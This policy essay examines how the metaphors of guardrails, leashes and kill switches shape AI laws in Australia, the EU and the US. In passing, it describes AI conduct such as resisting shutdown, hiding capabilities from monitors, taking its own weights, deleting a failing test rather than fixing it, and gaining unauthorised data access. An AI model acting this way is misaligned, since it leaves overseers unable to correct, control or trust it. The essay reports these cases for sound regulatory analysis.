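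The classification would also need changes to cover control metaphors. A leash would presumably belong under "animal" and a sandbox under "container". A kill switch and a brake would both count as machines, which would hide the difference between stopping a system and slowing it. A guardrail could be part of a journey or a building. Stone had to settle similar cases by judgement and left it to later research to check whether different coders would make the same choices.

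Neither Reed nor Stone counts control metaphors in bills or hearings. Such a count would miss duties that drafters have put into technical language, as in H.R. 9917, and a rise in "guardrails" might only mean that legislators were introducing more AI bills. The date each metaphor first appeared would be more useful than the totals.

Researchers can also ask people for their own metaphors to bring out perceptions that are hard to put into words, as in *From tools to thieves* (2025), a large study of how the American public sees AI. This approach treats a metaphor as a sign of an attitude, and the same could be true of a legislator's metaphor. A senator who already fears AI may ask for a kill switch because of that fear, in which case the metaphor reflects the senator's view but did not cause it.

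### From readers to drafters

The participants in the crime experiments were students and online workers who spent a few minutes on a paragraph about an imaginary city. Drafters are specialists who may work on a bill for months. They can copy from older statutes, and colleagues and lobbyists will object to particular words. They also have to decide what a shutdown is, which companies must be able to carry one out and by when, whereas the participants chose only a general approach. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how metaphors affect a sponsor's first idea for a bill than of how they affect its clauses.

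Metaphors could affect lawmakers more or less than they affect participants in experiments. Steen and colleagues suggest that a metaphor may matter only when readers need it to understand the subject, and that most people understand crime well enough without one. Many legislators know much less about AI than about crime, and they hear the same metaphors for years. But they also hear competing metaphors, and the lawyers who draft for them are trained to ask what a word requires.

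The evidence about professionals is mostly anecdotal. Thibodeau and Boroditsky retell a case from the criminal justice scholar Kelling, in which a rapist attacked 11 girls over 15 months while the police, who wanted to set a trap, withheld information that might have protected some of them. Kelling blamed the police's image of themselves as hunters. But detectives often keep evidence secret for practical reasons, and the police might have done so here even if they hadn't seen themselves as hunters.

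A better test would give two groups of professional drafters the same instructions for an AI bill, except that one group would be asked for a "kill switch" and the other for a "brake". If the metaphor matters, the first group should more often write a duty to stop the system completely, and the second should more often allow for slowing it down. Finding enough drafters would be difficult. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as small as 61 against 53 per cent, researchers would need roughly 660 people in each group, far more than a legislative drafting office is likely to employ.

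## Guardrails and leashes: fixed limits or supervised management

"Guardrails" is probably the most popular control metaphor in AI policy, and politicians with very different plans have used it. In October 2023 Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, called for "government-imposed guardrails", as Coglianese and Crum record. Four months later Senator Elizabeth Warren warned that algorithms would make existing problems worse without "significant guardrails". Governor Gavin Newsom of California asked for "proactive guardrails" in his 2024 message vetoing SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most capable models.

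In November 2026, the CBS programme *60 Minutes* asked President Donald Trump whether the United States should accept AI's risks to stay ahead of China. Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", so long as regulation did not put the country in "a deep second position" behind China, which he said had no such restrictions, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). China has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023. In September, Scripps News' *Trump downplays need for AI guardrails as industry leaders call for regulation* (2026) had reported nearly the opposite attitude. The November remark may signal a real change, but Trump mentioned no duty, company or enforcement authority.

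A senator can use "guardrails" to demand regulation and a governor can use it while vetoing some, so the word gives a drafter little guidance. It might still shape a law if a government built a set of duties around it, as Australia's did.

### Australia's ten guardrails

Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in its *Proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024), proposed ten duties and called each one a guardrail. They would have applied to developers and deployers of high-risk AI, and to developers of general-purpose models. ADM+S Centre's *Australian Government proposes 'Mandatory Guardrails' for High-Risk AI* quotes the minister, Ed Husic, as saying that people wanted protections "if things go off the rails". That phrase refers to trains rather than cars, so he probably was not thinking carefully about the guardrail metaphor.

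The table separates what each duty would have fixed in advance from what it would have left to the organisation.

| Guardrail | Fixed in advance | Left to the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Publish an accountability process | It must cover policies, roles and staff training | What the policies are |
| 2. Manage risks | The process must consider effects on people and society before the system is in use | Which measures to take, in proportion to the risk |
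| 3. Protect systems and govern data | Training data must be legal, and its sources disclosed | How to check quality and reduce bias |
| 4. Test and monitor | Tests must come before release, and monitoring must continue afterwards | Methods and measures of performance |
| 5. Enable human control | A qualified person must be able to understand the system and intervene | Whether to intervene in real time or review decisions later |
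| 6. Inform end-users | People must learn when AI helps make decisions about them or is talking to them | How to label AI-generated content, using "best efforts" |
| 7. Let people challenge outcomes | There must be an internal complaints process | How to run it |
| 8. Share information with other firms in the supply chain | Developers must describe capabilities, limits and data sources, and deployers must report serious failures to developers | How to protect trade secrets while doing so |
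| 9. Keep records | The records must cover design, data, testing and oversight | Little, though small firms might keep simpler records |
| 10. Assess conformity | An assessment must come before release and again after major changes | Possibly the assessment itself |

Only a few of these guardrails resemble a roadside barrier. The ban on illegal training data does, because good management would not excuse training a model on child sexual abuse material. The duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine is also fairly rigid. But most of the others require an organisation to have a process and let it work out the details. The department wrote that the guardrails "are not static", unlike a roadside barrier.

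The department disclosed the origin of the duties, so nobody has to infer it from similar wording. It drew on the EU AI Act and Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, and for seven of the ten guardrails it points to a counterpart in one or both. Guardrail 4, for example, follows the EU's rules on monitoring products after their release. The borrowed-template account predicts this kind of borrowing.

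The guardrail image also left open who would enforce the duties. The department offered three options: adding the guardrails to existing laws sector by sector, passing a framework law that existing regulators would enforce, or passing an Australian AI Act with its own enforcement arrangements. The ten guardrails would have been the same under each option, but a company that ignored a guardrail could have faced quite different authorities and penalties.

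### How the guardrails lost their name

In the same month, the department also published its *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024), which contains ten guardrails designed to be consistent with the mandatory ones. The government was therefore using "guardrails" both for duties it meant to enforce and for advice that companies could ignore. It had already concluded in January 2024 that voluntary guardrails were not enough to prevent harm.

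The voluntary guardrails were the first to change. In October 2025 the National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025) condensed the ten guardrails into six "essential practices", cut redundant language and extended the advice to developers as well as deployers. Allens' *Governance doesn't stand still* (2025), a law firm's note for clients, treats the new guidance as a replacement for the old standard. "Practices" describes the content of the guardrails much better than "guardrails" did. The extension to developers is a real change, but neither word explains it, since both words apply equally well to developers and deployers.

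Australia's National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 dropped the proposed mandatory guardrails and relied on existing laws instead, as IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap* reported. In *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) called this "a major reversal".

In July 2026 the government again promised binding rules, now called "Australian Standards for AI" rather than guardrails, in the Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests*. A new Office of AI would draft them, with legislation to follow in early 2027, according to ACS's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. In the trade press, GovTech Review's *Government's AI safety priorities announced* still described the plan as "AI policy guardrails".

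On 10 November 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that the standards would require frontier AI companies to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls through development and deployment, and notify the government quickly of incidents (Xinhua, *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers*, 2026). A new regulator will be able to impose significant penalties. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) also called the measures safeguards, while Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) referred to legislated standards.

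These duties differ importantly from the ten guardrails. The new standards call for independent evaluation, while Guardrail 10 might have let developers assess themselves. Companies must now report incidents to the government, rather than have deployers report failures to developers, as Guardrail 8 proposed. But the November standards cover only frontier companies, so an employer that screens applicants with an ordinary model would be subject only to whatever existing law applies.

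The change from "guardrails" to "standards" probably caused none of this. An incident explains the reporting duty much better. The government commissioned a review in September, after OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access in June to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The reviewers recommended that the government consider mandatory incident reporting. The breach doesn't explain everything, though, because the government had already promised legislation in July, before it commissioned the review.

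### Guardrails in software

Engineers use "guardrails" differently, to mean filters placed around a model. A company that runs a chatbot can put a separate program, often a smaller AI model, between the user and the main model. The program checks each request and blocks those in a forbidden category, such as requests for instructions for making a weapon. A second check examines the answer before the user sees it and may replace it with a refusal. These filters leave the model itself unchanged, so anyone who obtains a copy of its weights can run it without them.

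"Guardrail" can mean software that restrains a model or a law that restrains the organisation responsible for it. Confusing the two in a document could cause harm. If a legislator asks for guardrails and a company replies that its chatbot already has them, both may be satisfied, even though a filter on a finished product does nothing about biased training data, stolen weights or an accident during an internal test.

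The guardrails in the Australian proposals are all duties on organisations. A company could not meet them just by installing a filter, though it might choose a filter as one of its measures under guardrail 2. The proposals also include a case study of a binding code that comes much closer to requiring filters, though nobody calls it a guardrail. The code requires search engines to take steps against AI-generated terrorist and child exploitation material.

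Coglianese and Crum also use both meanings but keep them distinct. They expect firms under a legal leash to install "internal guardrails." They also accept that a law might require a chatbot to respond in a set way, such as by giving details of a crisis hotline, when someone asks for instructions for self-harm. Such a law would be a legal guardrail that requires a software guardrail.

Politicians' speeches and press releases are harder to judge. The "guardrails" in the press release for the AI Kill Switch Act sound like the engineers' kind. Trump's remark fits either kind. So people may confuse the two, perhaps often in conversation, but these texts don't show that the confusion has changed a legal duty.

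### The argument for leashes

Coglianese and Crum think that the word does harm even when everyone knows it refers to law. Because a road guardrail is fixed in place, they take the word to imply prescriptive rules, such as a city's ban on facial recognition or the requirements in Article 10 of the EU AI Act for the statistical properties of training data. (A ban on a whole technology, they concede, might be more of a roadblock.)

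To write such a rule, a regulator has to know in advance which actions or results are right. Coglianese and Crum argue that this is usually impossible with AI because systems differ in their purposes, internal design, training and data, and they keep changing. If a regulator forbids developers to use race as a variable, for example, a model can still learn to discriminate by using postal codes that correlate with race. The ban could also stop developers from using the information they need to detect the discrimination.

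In "Leashes, Not Guardrails," Cary Coglianese and Colton Crum also object that the guardrail metaphor suggests lawmakers can write the rules and stop worrying, since a road guardrail needs nobody to hold it. A leash needs a holder, so they pair it with management-based regulation, in which firms continually plan, act, check and revise. The US standards agency NIST has a voluntary framework built on a similar cycle. Regulators can vary the strength of the leash. A large dog in a playground needs a stronger one than a small dog in the wilderness, and a model that has leaked sensitive data may need more frequent monitoring, or a plan that the regulator has to approve.

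The argument against fixed rules is strong for general-purpose models but weaker for narrow products, where the regulator often knows what a good result looks like. Coglianese and Crum accept, for example, that an AI-assisted car brake can undergo the same performance test as any other brake.

But the argument doesn't depend on the word "guardrails". It opposes prescriptive rules, so it applies to people who say "guardrails" only if they mean such rules. The Australian department clearly did not mean prescriptive rules, or at least not mainly.

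### Articles 5 and 9 of the EU AI Act

Coglianese and Crum write that the new AI policies are "often misleadingly characterized" as guardrails when most of them work like leashes. Their main example is the EU AI Act, which contains both kinds of rule.

Article 5 bans certain practices, including social scoring and scraping facial images to build recognition databases. A company cannot make social scoring lawful by managing it carefully. Article 9 instead requires developers of high-risk systems to run risk management as a "continuous iterative process" over the system's whole life. They must identify foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, look for new ones after release, and take measures against them. The article does not specify which risks a recruitment tool has or what its developer should do about each.

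So the classification works reasonably well, although the two kinds of rule are less separate than the metaphors suggest. A high-risk system has to satisfy both Article 9 and the more prescriptive Article 10. The Act also sets fines for breaking either kind of rule, up to 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover for a banned practice and up to 3 per cent for failing in duties such as risk management.

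The bans also took effect much sooner. Article 5 has applied since February 2025, whereas the EU has postponed Article 9 and other high-risk duties, partly to allow more time for the technical standards. The leash image obscures a drawback of flexible duties. A firm can learn what a ban requires by reading it, but it needs a good deal of guidance to know what counts as adequate risk management.

The wording of Article 9 suggests that it drew on an older source rather than on either image. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices tells manufacturers to establish, implement, document and maintain a risk management system, and describes risk management as a continuous iterative process throughout the entire lifecycle of a device. Article 9 uses the same four verbs and almost the same description. Australia's guardrail 2 would have required organisations to "establish, implement and maintain"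 risk management processes. The clause seems to have passed from medical device regulation to AI, and calling it a guardrail in Australia did not make it more rigid.

This is decent evidence that the word "guardrail" did not determine the content of the duties. It is better evidence than Coglianese and Crum's examples, the EU AI Act and a 2023 executive order by President Joe Biden that Trump has since rescinded, because the people talking about guardrails in those cases may have been commentators who had no part in the drafting. In Australia, the department that wrote the duties also chose the word and put it in the title, yet it still produced mostly management duties. The word might have had some subtler influence, for instance by making regulation sound less restrictive to ministers, but that would have affected whether Australia proposed any duties rather than what they contained.

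### Whether supervised management works

Researchers have studied management-based regulation in other industries. Coglianese and Crum cite a 2007 study by Lori Bennear, which found reductions in toxic air pollution in American states that made factories plan how to prevent pollution. They also cite a 2017 study by Travis Minor and Matt Parrett, which found a fall in foodborne illness under a federal rule for juice producers. The rule follows HACCP (hazard analysis and critical control points), a method in which a producer works out where contamination could enter its process and sets up controls at those points. Coglianese and Crum do not report the size of either effect, so their article does not show how much a similar law might reduce the risk from AI.

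The juice rule is also an awkward example for anyone who wants leashes instead of guardrails. Besides a plan, it sets a strict, fixed performance standard, requiring a treatment that reduces the most relevant harmful microbes at least 100,000-fold. The fall in illness after the whole rule took effect may be due partly to the planning and partly to the standard, and we can't tell from it how much each contributed.

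Food safety is also easier to measure than AI safety. An inspector can test juice for bacteria, and people agree that bacteria in juice are bad, but no comparable test shows whether a general-purpose model is safe in all its uses. Coglianese and Crum argue that this supports management-based regulation, since a regulator who can't specify good results can at least make firms look for bad ones. But the lack of a test also makes the firms' work hard to check, because a regulator who knows too little to write a good rule may also fail to notice flaws in a firm's plan.

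That matters because the firm holds the leash, while the regulator watches from a distance. A firm that profits from letting its system run has a reason to hold the leash loosely, and it also writes the plan by which others will judge it. Coglianese and Crum recognise the danger that firms will "go through the motions" when producing the required analyses. They propose audits by regulators or third parties with access to information about how a model was trained and how it operates. This seems right, but most of the protection then depends on the auditors, and Australia's guardrail 10 left open whether there would be any outside assessors.

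One of Coglianese and Crum's own cases illustrates the problem. In 2018 a self-driving test car killed a woman who was crossing a road in Arizona at night. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not classify her. The human behind the wheel, who was supposed to take over if the system failed, was allegedly watching television on a phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's safety plan might have asked for more testing at night. They may be right, but the car was already on a leash, since a person was assigned to supervise it, and that person had stopped paying attention.

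### In defence of guardrails

A physical guardrail works even when the driver is asleep. Similarly, a legal ban on a particular use of AI does not depend on whether the firm's managers are conscientious, and an outsider can often tell whether someone has broken it. This reliability may be worth some loss of flexibility when a harm is severe and easy to describe.

Guardrails also leave more freedom than Coglianese and Crum suggest. Drivers choose their own speed, lane and destination, and most never touch the barrier. Coglianese and Crum describe a guardrail as keeping behaviour on a "predetermined path", which sounds more like a railway. A law that banned a handful of catastrophic uses and left the rest unregulated would fit the guardrail metaphor well, and it would leave more room for experiment than a law requiring every developer to document and update a risk plan.

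Urs Gasser and Viktor Mayer-Schönberger use the word more broadly in their book *Guardrails: Guiding Human Decisions in the Age of AI* (2024). Their guardrails are the norms and rules, including laws, through which a society guides people's decisions. They favour guardrails that leave individuals a real choice and can change with circumstances, and they are wary of technology that decides for people. Much of this is close to what Coglianese and Crum want from a leash. They also prefer adaptable rules with humans in charge, although they want policymakers to stop using the word "guardrails".

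In practice, drafters have to decide which harms a regulator can describe well enough to prohibit. Coglianese and Crum agree that a law can combine targeted fixed rules with a general duty to manage risks, and the EU AI Act does so. Drafters then have to choose between a guardrail and a leash for each harm, and the metaphors are of little help in choosing.

### "Leash" and "unleash"

Legislators have made little use of the term "leash." Coglianese and Crum recommend it to policymakers but cite no law or bill that uses it. Politicians may have good reason to avoid the word, because it makes AI sound like an animal that might bite. That would displease the industry and anyone who hopes to attract its investment.

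"Unleash" has been more successful than "leash." Members of Congress introduced the Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act in 2024 and again in 2025. The word implies that existing rules are holding back something that would do good if it were free, which works only if the listener imagines a friendly animal. Supporters can use it to argue for fewer rules before anyone has named a rule to remove.

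The bill would let financial firms test AI projects without following certain existing rules, provided that a regulator had approved their alternative plan for complying. Although the bill's name suggests taking firms off a leash, this arrangement is a leash in Coglianese and Crum's sense, because each firm writes its own plan and answers to a regulator for it.

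## Kill switches in American AI bills, 2024 to 2026

"Kill switch" is narrower than "guardrail". It refers to a power to turn something off, so anyone can check whether a law with that label contains such a power and who holds it. Two prominent American bills have included such a power. California's SB 1047, from 2024, did not use the term, while H.R. 9917, the federal bill from July 2026, has it in the title. Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047, has since also asked for a kill switch. The phrase was already familiar in Washington from a 2010 argument about an "internet kill switch".

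### "Full shutdown" in SB 1047

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and both houses had passed it by the end of August. In its final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) applied mainly to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. Before starting to train one, a developer had to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown". The definition of "full shutdown" changed as the bill moved through the legislature, mostly because of a dispute over open models, whose weights anyone can download.

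In the February version, a full shutdown meant stopping a model, with all its copies and derivatives, on every computer in the custody, control or possession of "a person". The definition did not say that the person had to be the developer. But a developer cannot reliably stop a copy that a stranger runs on their own computers. If the duty extended to those copies, a developer could comply only by keeping the weights private, and the shutdown rule would in effect have banned releasing the largest models.

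By June the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection was trying to calm these fears. Its *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for legislators, explains that developers would need to be able to shut down only models "they themselves control". It says open-source users need not worry because "the models they download will not contain an immutable kill switch". The committee used "kill switch" for something the bill would not do. Wiener's statement in the same analysis calls the bill's rules "guardrails".

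The June definition was less clear than the committee's reassurance. It listed the training of a model, the model itself, and "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer", so the control condition applied only to derivatives. Because an unmodified copy counted as a derivative, downloaded copies were probably already outside the duty. The final version removed the doubt by applying "controlled by a developer" to the model as well.

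Those four words greatly affected what the bill would achieve, and the image of a kill switch cannot explain them, because a switch that leaves most copies running is a poor kill switch. The bargaining account fits better, since an organised group objected and legislators changed the text towards what the group wanted. Feasibility would also explain the change, because a legislature gains little by requiring something nobody can do.

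Under SB 1047, someone who fine-tuned a model with released weights (trained it further on new data) became the developer of a new model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost over $10 million. That developer then needed a shutdown capability for the new model. The bill also required operators of very large computing clusters to be able to shut down a customer's resources when the customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. This requirement comes closer to a literal switch than anything else in SB 1047, because the operator controls the machines. But neither duty would have applied to a criminal group running a downloaded model on a modest number of rented computers.

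The committee's summary of the June version and the final text also differ on enforcement.

| Point | June 2024 version | Final version, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What a full shutdown stops | "Any" of training, the model, and derivatives that a developer controls | "All" of training, and models and derivatives that a developer controls |
| Duty of cluster operators | Be able to shut down resources that train a covered model | Be able to shut down resources that train or operate a customer's models |
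| Critical infrastructure | No duty in the committee's summary | The developer must take the risk of disruption into account |
| Court-ordered shutdown | A listed remedy, along with deletion of the model and its weights | Not listed, though a court may issue injunctions and "any other relief" it finds appropriate |
| Maximum fine | 10 per cent of development costs, excluding labour, then 30 per cent for later violations | 10 per cent of the cost of training compute, then 30 per cent for later violations |

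The change from "any" to "all" made the duty stricter. Under the June wording, a developer that could halt a training run but not a finished model might have argued that it already had the capability for a full shutdown.

If a hospital network or a power company depends on a model, stopping it at once could do more harm than letting it run for another hour. The California Legislature therefore included a clause on infrastructure that required a developer to weigh that risk "as appropriate" when shutting down a model. The clause did not forbid a shutdown that would disrupt infrastructure or require the developer to arrange a substitute.

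SB 1047 would not have let any official use the kill switch. It required the developer to write a safety protocol describing "in detail the conditions under which a developer would enact a full shutdown", publish a redacted copy, and let California's Attorney General see the rest on request. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. In Coglianese and Crum's terms, this arrangement is a leash. The bill did not specify when a developer had to stop a model, so a developer could have set a very high threshold for doing so. The main protection against that was a general duty of reasonable care, and a court could have compared one developer's protocol with those of others.

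The Attorney General could sue for a violation, but could collect the percentage fines only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the fine could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. If an auditor found that a developer had no working shutdown capability before any such harm or threat arose, the state could ask a court to order the developer to build the capability, but could not collect those fines.

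### The veto and SB 53

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. According to a later CalMatters summary, he argued that it would curtail innovation. His veto message focused on which models the bill covered. He objected that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was operating in a high-risk setting. These criticisms concern the bill's thresholds and would apply equally to a bill with no shutdown duty.

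Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which Wiener had also written. *California SB 53 September 2025*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists its main requirements: large developers must publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and issue transparency reports, and a state office collects reports of serious incidents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gives the deadline for those reports as 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent threat. The law doesn't require developers to be able to shut a model down, though they may describe a shutdown procedure in their frameworks.

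Newsom's veto of SB 1047 is a much likelier reason than a change of metaphor for why SB 53 lacks a shutdown duty, since the two bills had the same sponsor and dealt with much the same risks. After the veto, Newsom assembled a group of experts, and SB 53 followed their recommendations, which emphasised transparency. A sponsor who wanted a law had good reason to stay close to what the governor's own experts had proposed.

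### Who and what H.R. 9917 covers

H.R. 9917 would add a section to the Homeland Security Act of 2002. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the government's cybersecurity agency, would have 90 days to issue rules and would then update them every year.

The bill covers a system only if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company must also operate the system or a product that incorporates it, make it available to third parties through a hosted service or something similar, and, together with its affiliates, have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A firm that had just spent $300 million on a model and was earning $50 million from it would be exempt. The bill also excludes academic and non-commercial use.

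The sponsors' press release refers to "covered developers", but the bill does not require the company to have developed the system. A cloud provider that made $500 million from hosting another firm's open model would apparently qualify.

The federal bill, H.R. 9917, partly resembles California's SB 1047. Both use $100 million of computing power at cloud prices as a threshold, require a "capability" rather than a device, and mention the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The shared $100 million figure is weak evidence by itself because it is such a round number, but together the parallels suggest that H.R. 9917 borrowed from SB 1047 or from something based on it.

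The Secretary's rules would have to require four technical capabilities:

- stopping inference, so that the system produces no more output
- ending users' access to the system
- suspending particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk
- shutting the system down

The rules would also require a company to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of becoming aware of it.

The Secretary need only "consider" requiring the gentler measures, a graduated framework in which a company could slow the system down, cut its computing power, disable a dangerous capability, suspend it, or move customers to a backup or an earlier version. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu says publicly that the bill would require companies to maintain the ability to throttle their systems, but the bill leaves that decision to the Secretary.

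The compulsory part of H.R. 9917 is closer to a switch than its section heading suggests, and the part that works like a brake is optional. A sponsor who was thinking of a switch might well arrange the bill this way, but so might a drafter who didn't want to write technical details into a statute. The compulsory list also includes suspending a single account, which someone picturing a kill switch would be unlikely to think of.

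SB 1047 defined its shutdown without calling it a kill switch. H.R. 9917 has "kill switch" in its title but doesn't define "shut down", leaving that to the Secretary's rules. Whether a shutdown includes deleting running copies, stopping internal use or halting further training would depend on those rules, and perhaps on a judge.

### The government's power to give an order

The Secretary could order a company to act after finding that a covered incident had occurred. There are four kinds of incident:

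- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that causes at least ten deaths or at least $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, which means that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

The last of these is very broad. Its examples are serious, such as a system that obtains its own weights without permission, but the definition does not require any damage. A programming agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the fault has arguably pursued an unintended goal. The Secretary could choose to ignore such cases, and any order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The bill's exclusion for structured testing also applies here, however serious the behaviour.

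In a release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praises the bill for letting the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". This slightly overstates the power, because the phrase "credible risk" appears in the optional framework for companies, while an emergency order requires an incident that has already happened. Concealment and loss of control count as incidents, so the Secretary could issue an order before anyone was hurt. But the Secretary could not issue one just because a model had shown in a laboratory that it could design a weapon.

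Before issuing an order, the Secretary would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to carry out the order, preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users and operators where feasible, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or other checks, and the Secretary would report to Congress.

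A company that disagreed would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order if it filed within 60 days. These procedures are ordinary in American regulatory law and don't obviously come from the image of a switch. They also provide a way to correct an order issued by mistake, which the image does not include.

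The bill sets two limits on fines, which some press reports confuse. The general limit is $2 million for each day of a violation. The limit is $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions, for instance by defying an order. Before imposing either fine, the Secretary must give notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and consider factors such as culpability and good faith. Minor violations and technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days are exempt.

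### A worked example

Suppose a covered firm's model, while running a logistics service for customers, does something nobody intended and causes $120 million of economic damage but no deaths. This is a covered incident because the damage exceeds $100 million and did not occur in a test.

The firm has 15 days to report it. Suppose the Secretary learns of it sooner and orders the firm to stop the model from producing output. The firm refuses and petitions for reconsideration at the end of the second day. If the Secretary doesn't reply, the petition fails at the end of the seventh day. By then the firm risks a penalty of up to $140 million, at $20 million a day. After ten days of defiance, the maximum is $200 million.

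If the firm had instead gone ten days without a working way to stop the model, and no order had been in force, the maximum would be 10 × $2 million, or $20 million.

For a firm that barely meets the revenue test, $200 million is 40 per cent of a year's revenue from the technology. A much larger firm might care less. Fines of $20 million a day add up to $7.3 billion a year, so a company that takes in more than that from a model would lose more revenue by obeying than it would pay in daily fines. The Secretary could then ask the US Attorney General to seek a federal court order, which few companies would want to defy.

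SB 1047 would have treated the same accident differently. Its threshold for "critical harm" from this kind of conduct was mass casualties or $500 million of damage, more than four times the loss in the example. The autonomous model's conduct also had to be something that would be a crime if a human did it with the necessary intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Critical harm was what developers had to take care to prevent under SB 1047, whereas the figure in H.R. 9917 determines when the government may intervene. California could still have sued if a violation of SB 1047 had caused the damage, and the fine for a first violation could have reached $10 million for a model whose training compute cost $100 million, but no state official could have issued an emergency order to stop the model.

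### Newsom's order and the November recommendations

On 18 September 2026 Newsom signed California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, which required the state's Government Operations Agency to submit recommendations by 16 November on the feasibility and likely effectiveness of four changes to state law. One was to create a "kill switch" (the quotation marks are in the order) for frontier models, with an independent organisation continually verifying that it worked. The others were outside auditors inside AI laboratories, independent checks of companies' safety documents, and a wider definition of the incidents that companies must report.

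*Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the bill that Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. The order also confirms that SB 53 had not kept the shutdown duty, since there would be little reason to study how to add something the law already contained. The order placed no duty on any company, and *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (CBS News, 2026) notes that it did not yet require a shutoff.

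The control metaphor is more prominent in this order than in H.R. 9917. It appears in the operative part, as an instruction to officials, and the order does not define it. The officials had to work out who would hold the switch, what it would stop and when to use it.

The California governor's office favored the phrase "kill switch" at first. The full headline of its 23 September press release, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026), mentions "advancing creation of a 'kill switch'". The recommendations became public on 18 November, and the subheading of the office's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) uses "emergency shutdown authority" instead. The press kept the older label, as in Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).

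The recommendations call for companies to develop "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their models, and for the state to have authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state would also set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. All of this needs legislation. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

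This sequence is the best state or federal example of a metaphor that came before a duty. Newsom asked for a kill switch by name, and two months later his officials proposed a shutdown duty. The sequence passes the test of dates, which is the weakest test for influence, but fails the test of peculiar detail because the recommendations contain nothing that only a switch would suggest. Their most important addition to SB 1047, the state's power to order a shutdown, was not in the description of the kill switch in Newsom's order. H.R. 9917 had proposed a similar federal power in July, so the officials had a model they could have copied.

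Another possible explanation is the incidents that the order cites, in which AI agents defeated security controls and hacked other companies, sometimes going undetected for months. A governor who faced that news would probably have returned to the idea of a shutdown, whatever it was called.

In November the label became less dramatic, but the proposed power grew from a switch that companies would maintain to one that the state could order them to use. If labels strongly influenced content, the milder label would probably have come with a milder proposal.

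### Arguments over the kill switch

Supporters of H.R. 9917 argue mainly that no law ensures that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down, an ability most people would assume the companies already have. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI makes this point in the release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Lieu adds that AI systems have moved from answering questions to taking actions, such as carrying out financial transactions. According to the release, federal officials also had to make awkward use of an export law to stop two of Anthropic's models. This is a decent argument for the emergency power in particular. If the government is going to stop models anyway, a law with deadlines, appeals and reports to Congress seems better than improvised use of a law written for another purpose.

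Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues that companies that can monitor and shut down their agents will win customers. He compares these controls to brakes, which he says "are the reason cars go fast". If he is right, companies already have a reason to build shutdown systems without a law. They have less reason to let the government use those systems or to prove to outsiders that they work.

The release also cites a poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. The result is plausible, but it doesn't help much in choosing between bills. A voter can favour an off switch without having a view on whether the Secretary of Homeland Security should control it, or whether $100 million of damage is the right threshold.

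Klaassen and Frazier complain that the who, what and when of a kill switch remain unclear. That is hard to dispute for the September order, which settled none of them. It is only partly right about H.R. 9917, which names the official who decides, requires consultation with two others, and lists the incidents that justify an order.

The bill is much less clear about what an order would shut off. An "artificial intelligence system" includes any software that operates autonomously by using AI, so an order might apply to one product, to the model underneath it or to every product that uses the model. A company might run several versions of a model for millions of customers when only one version had caused the problem. The proportionality requirement would help a court limit an excessive order, but the court might not rule until weeks after the shutdown.

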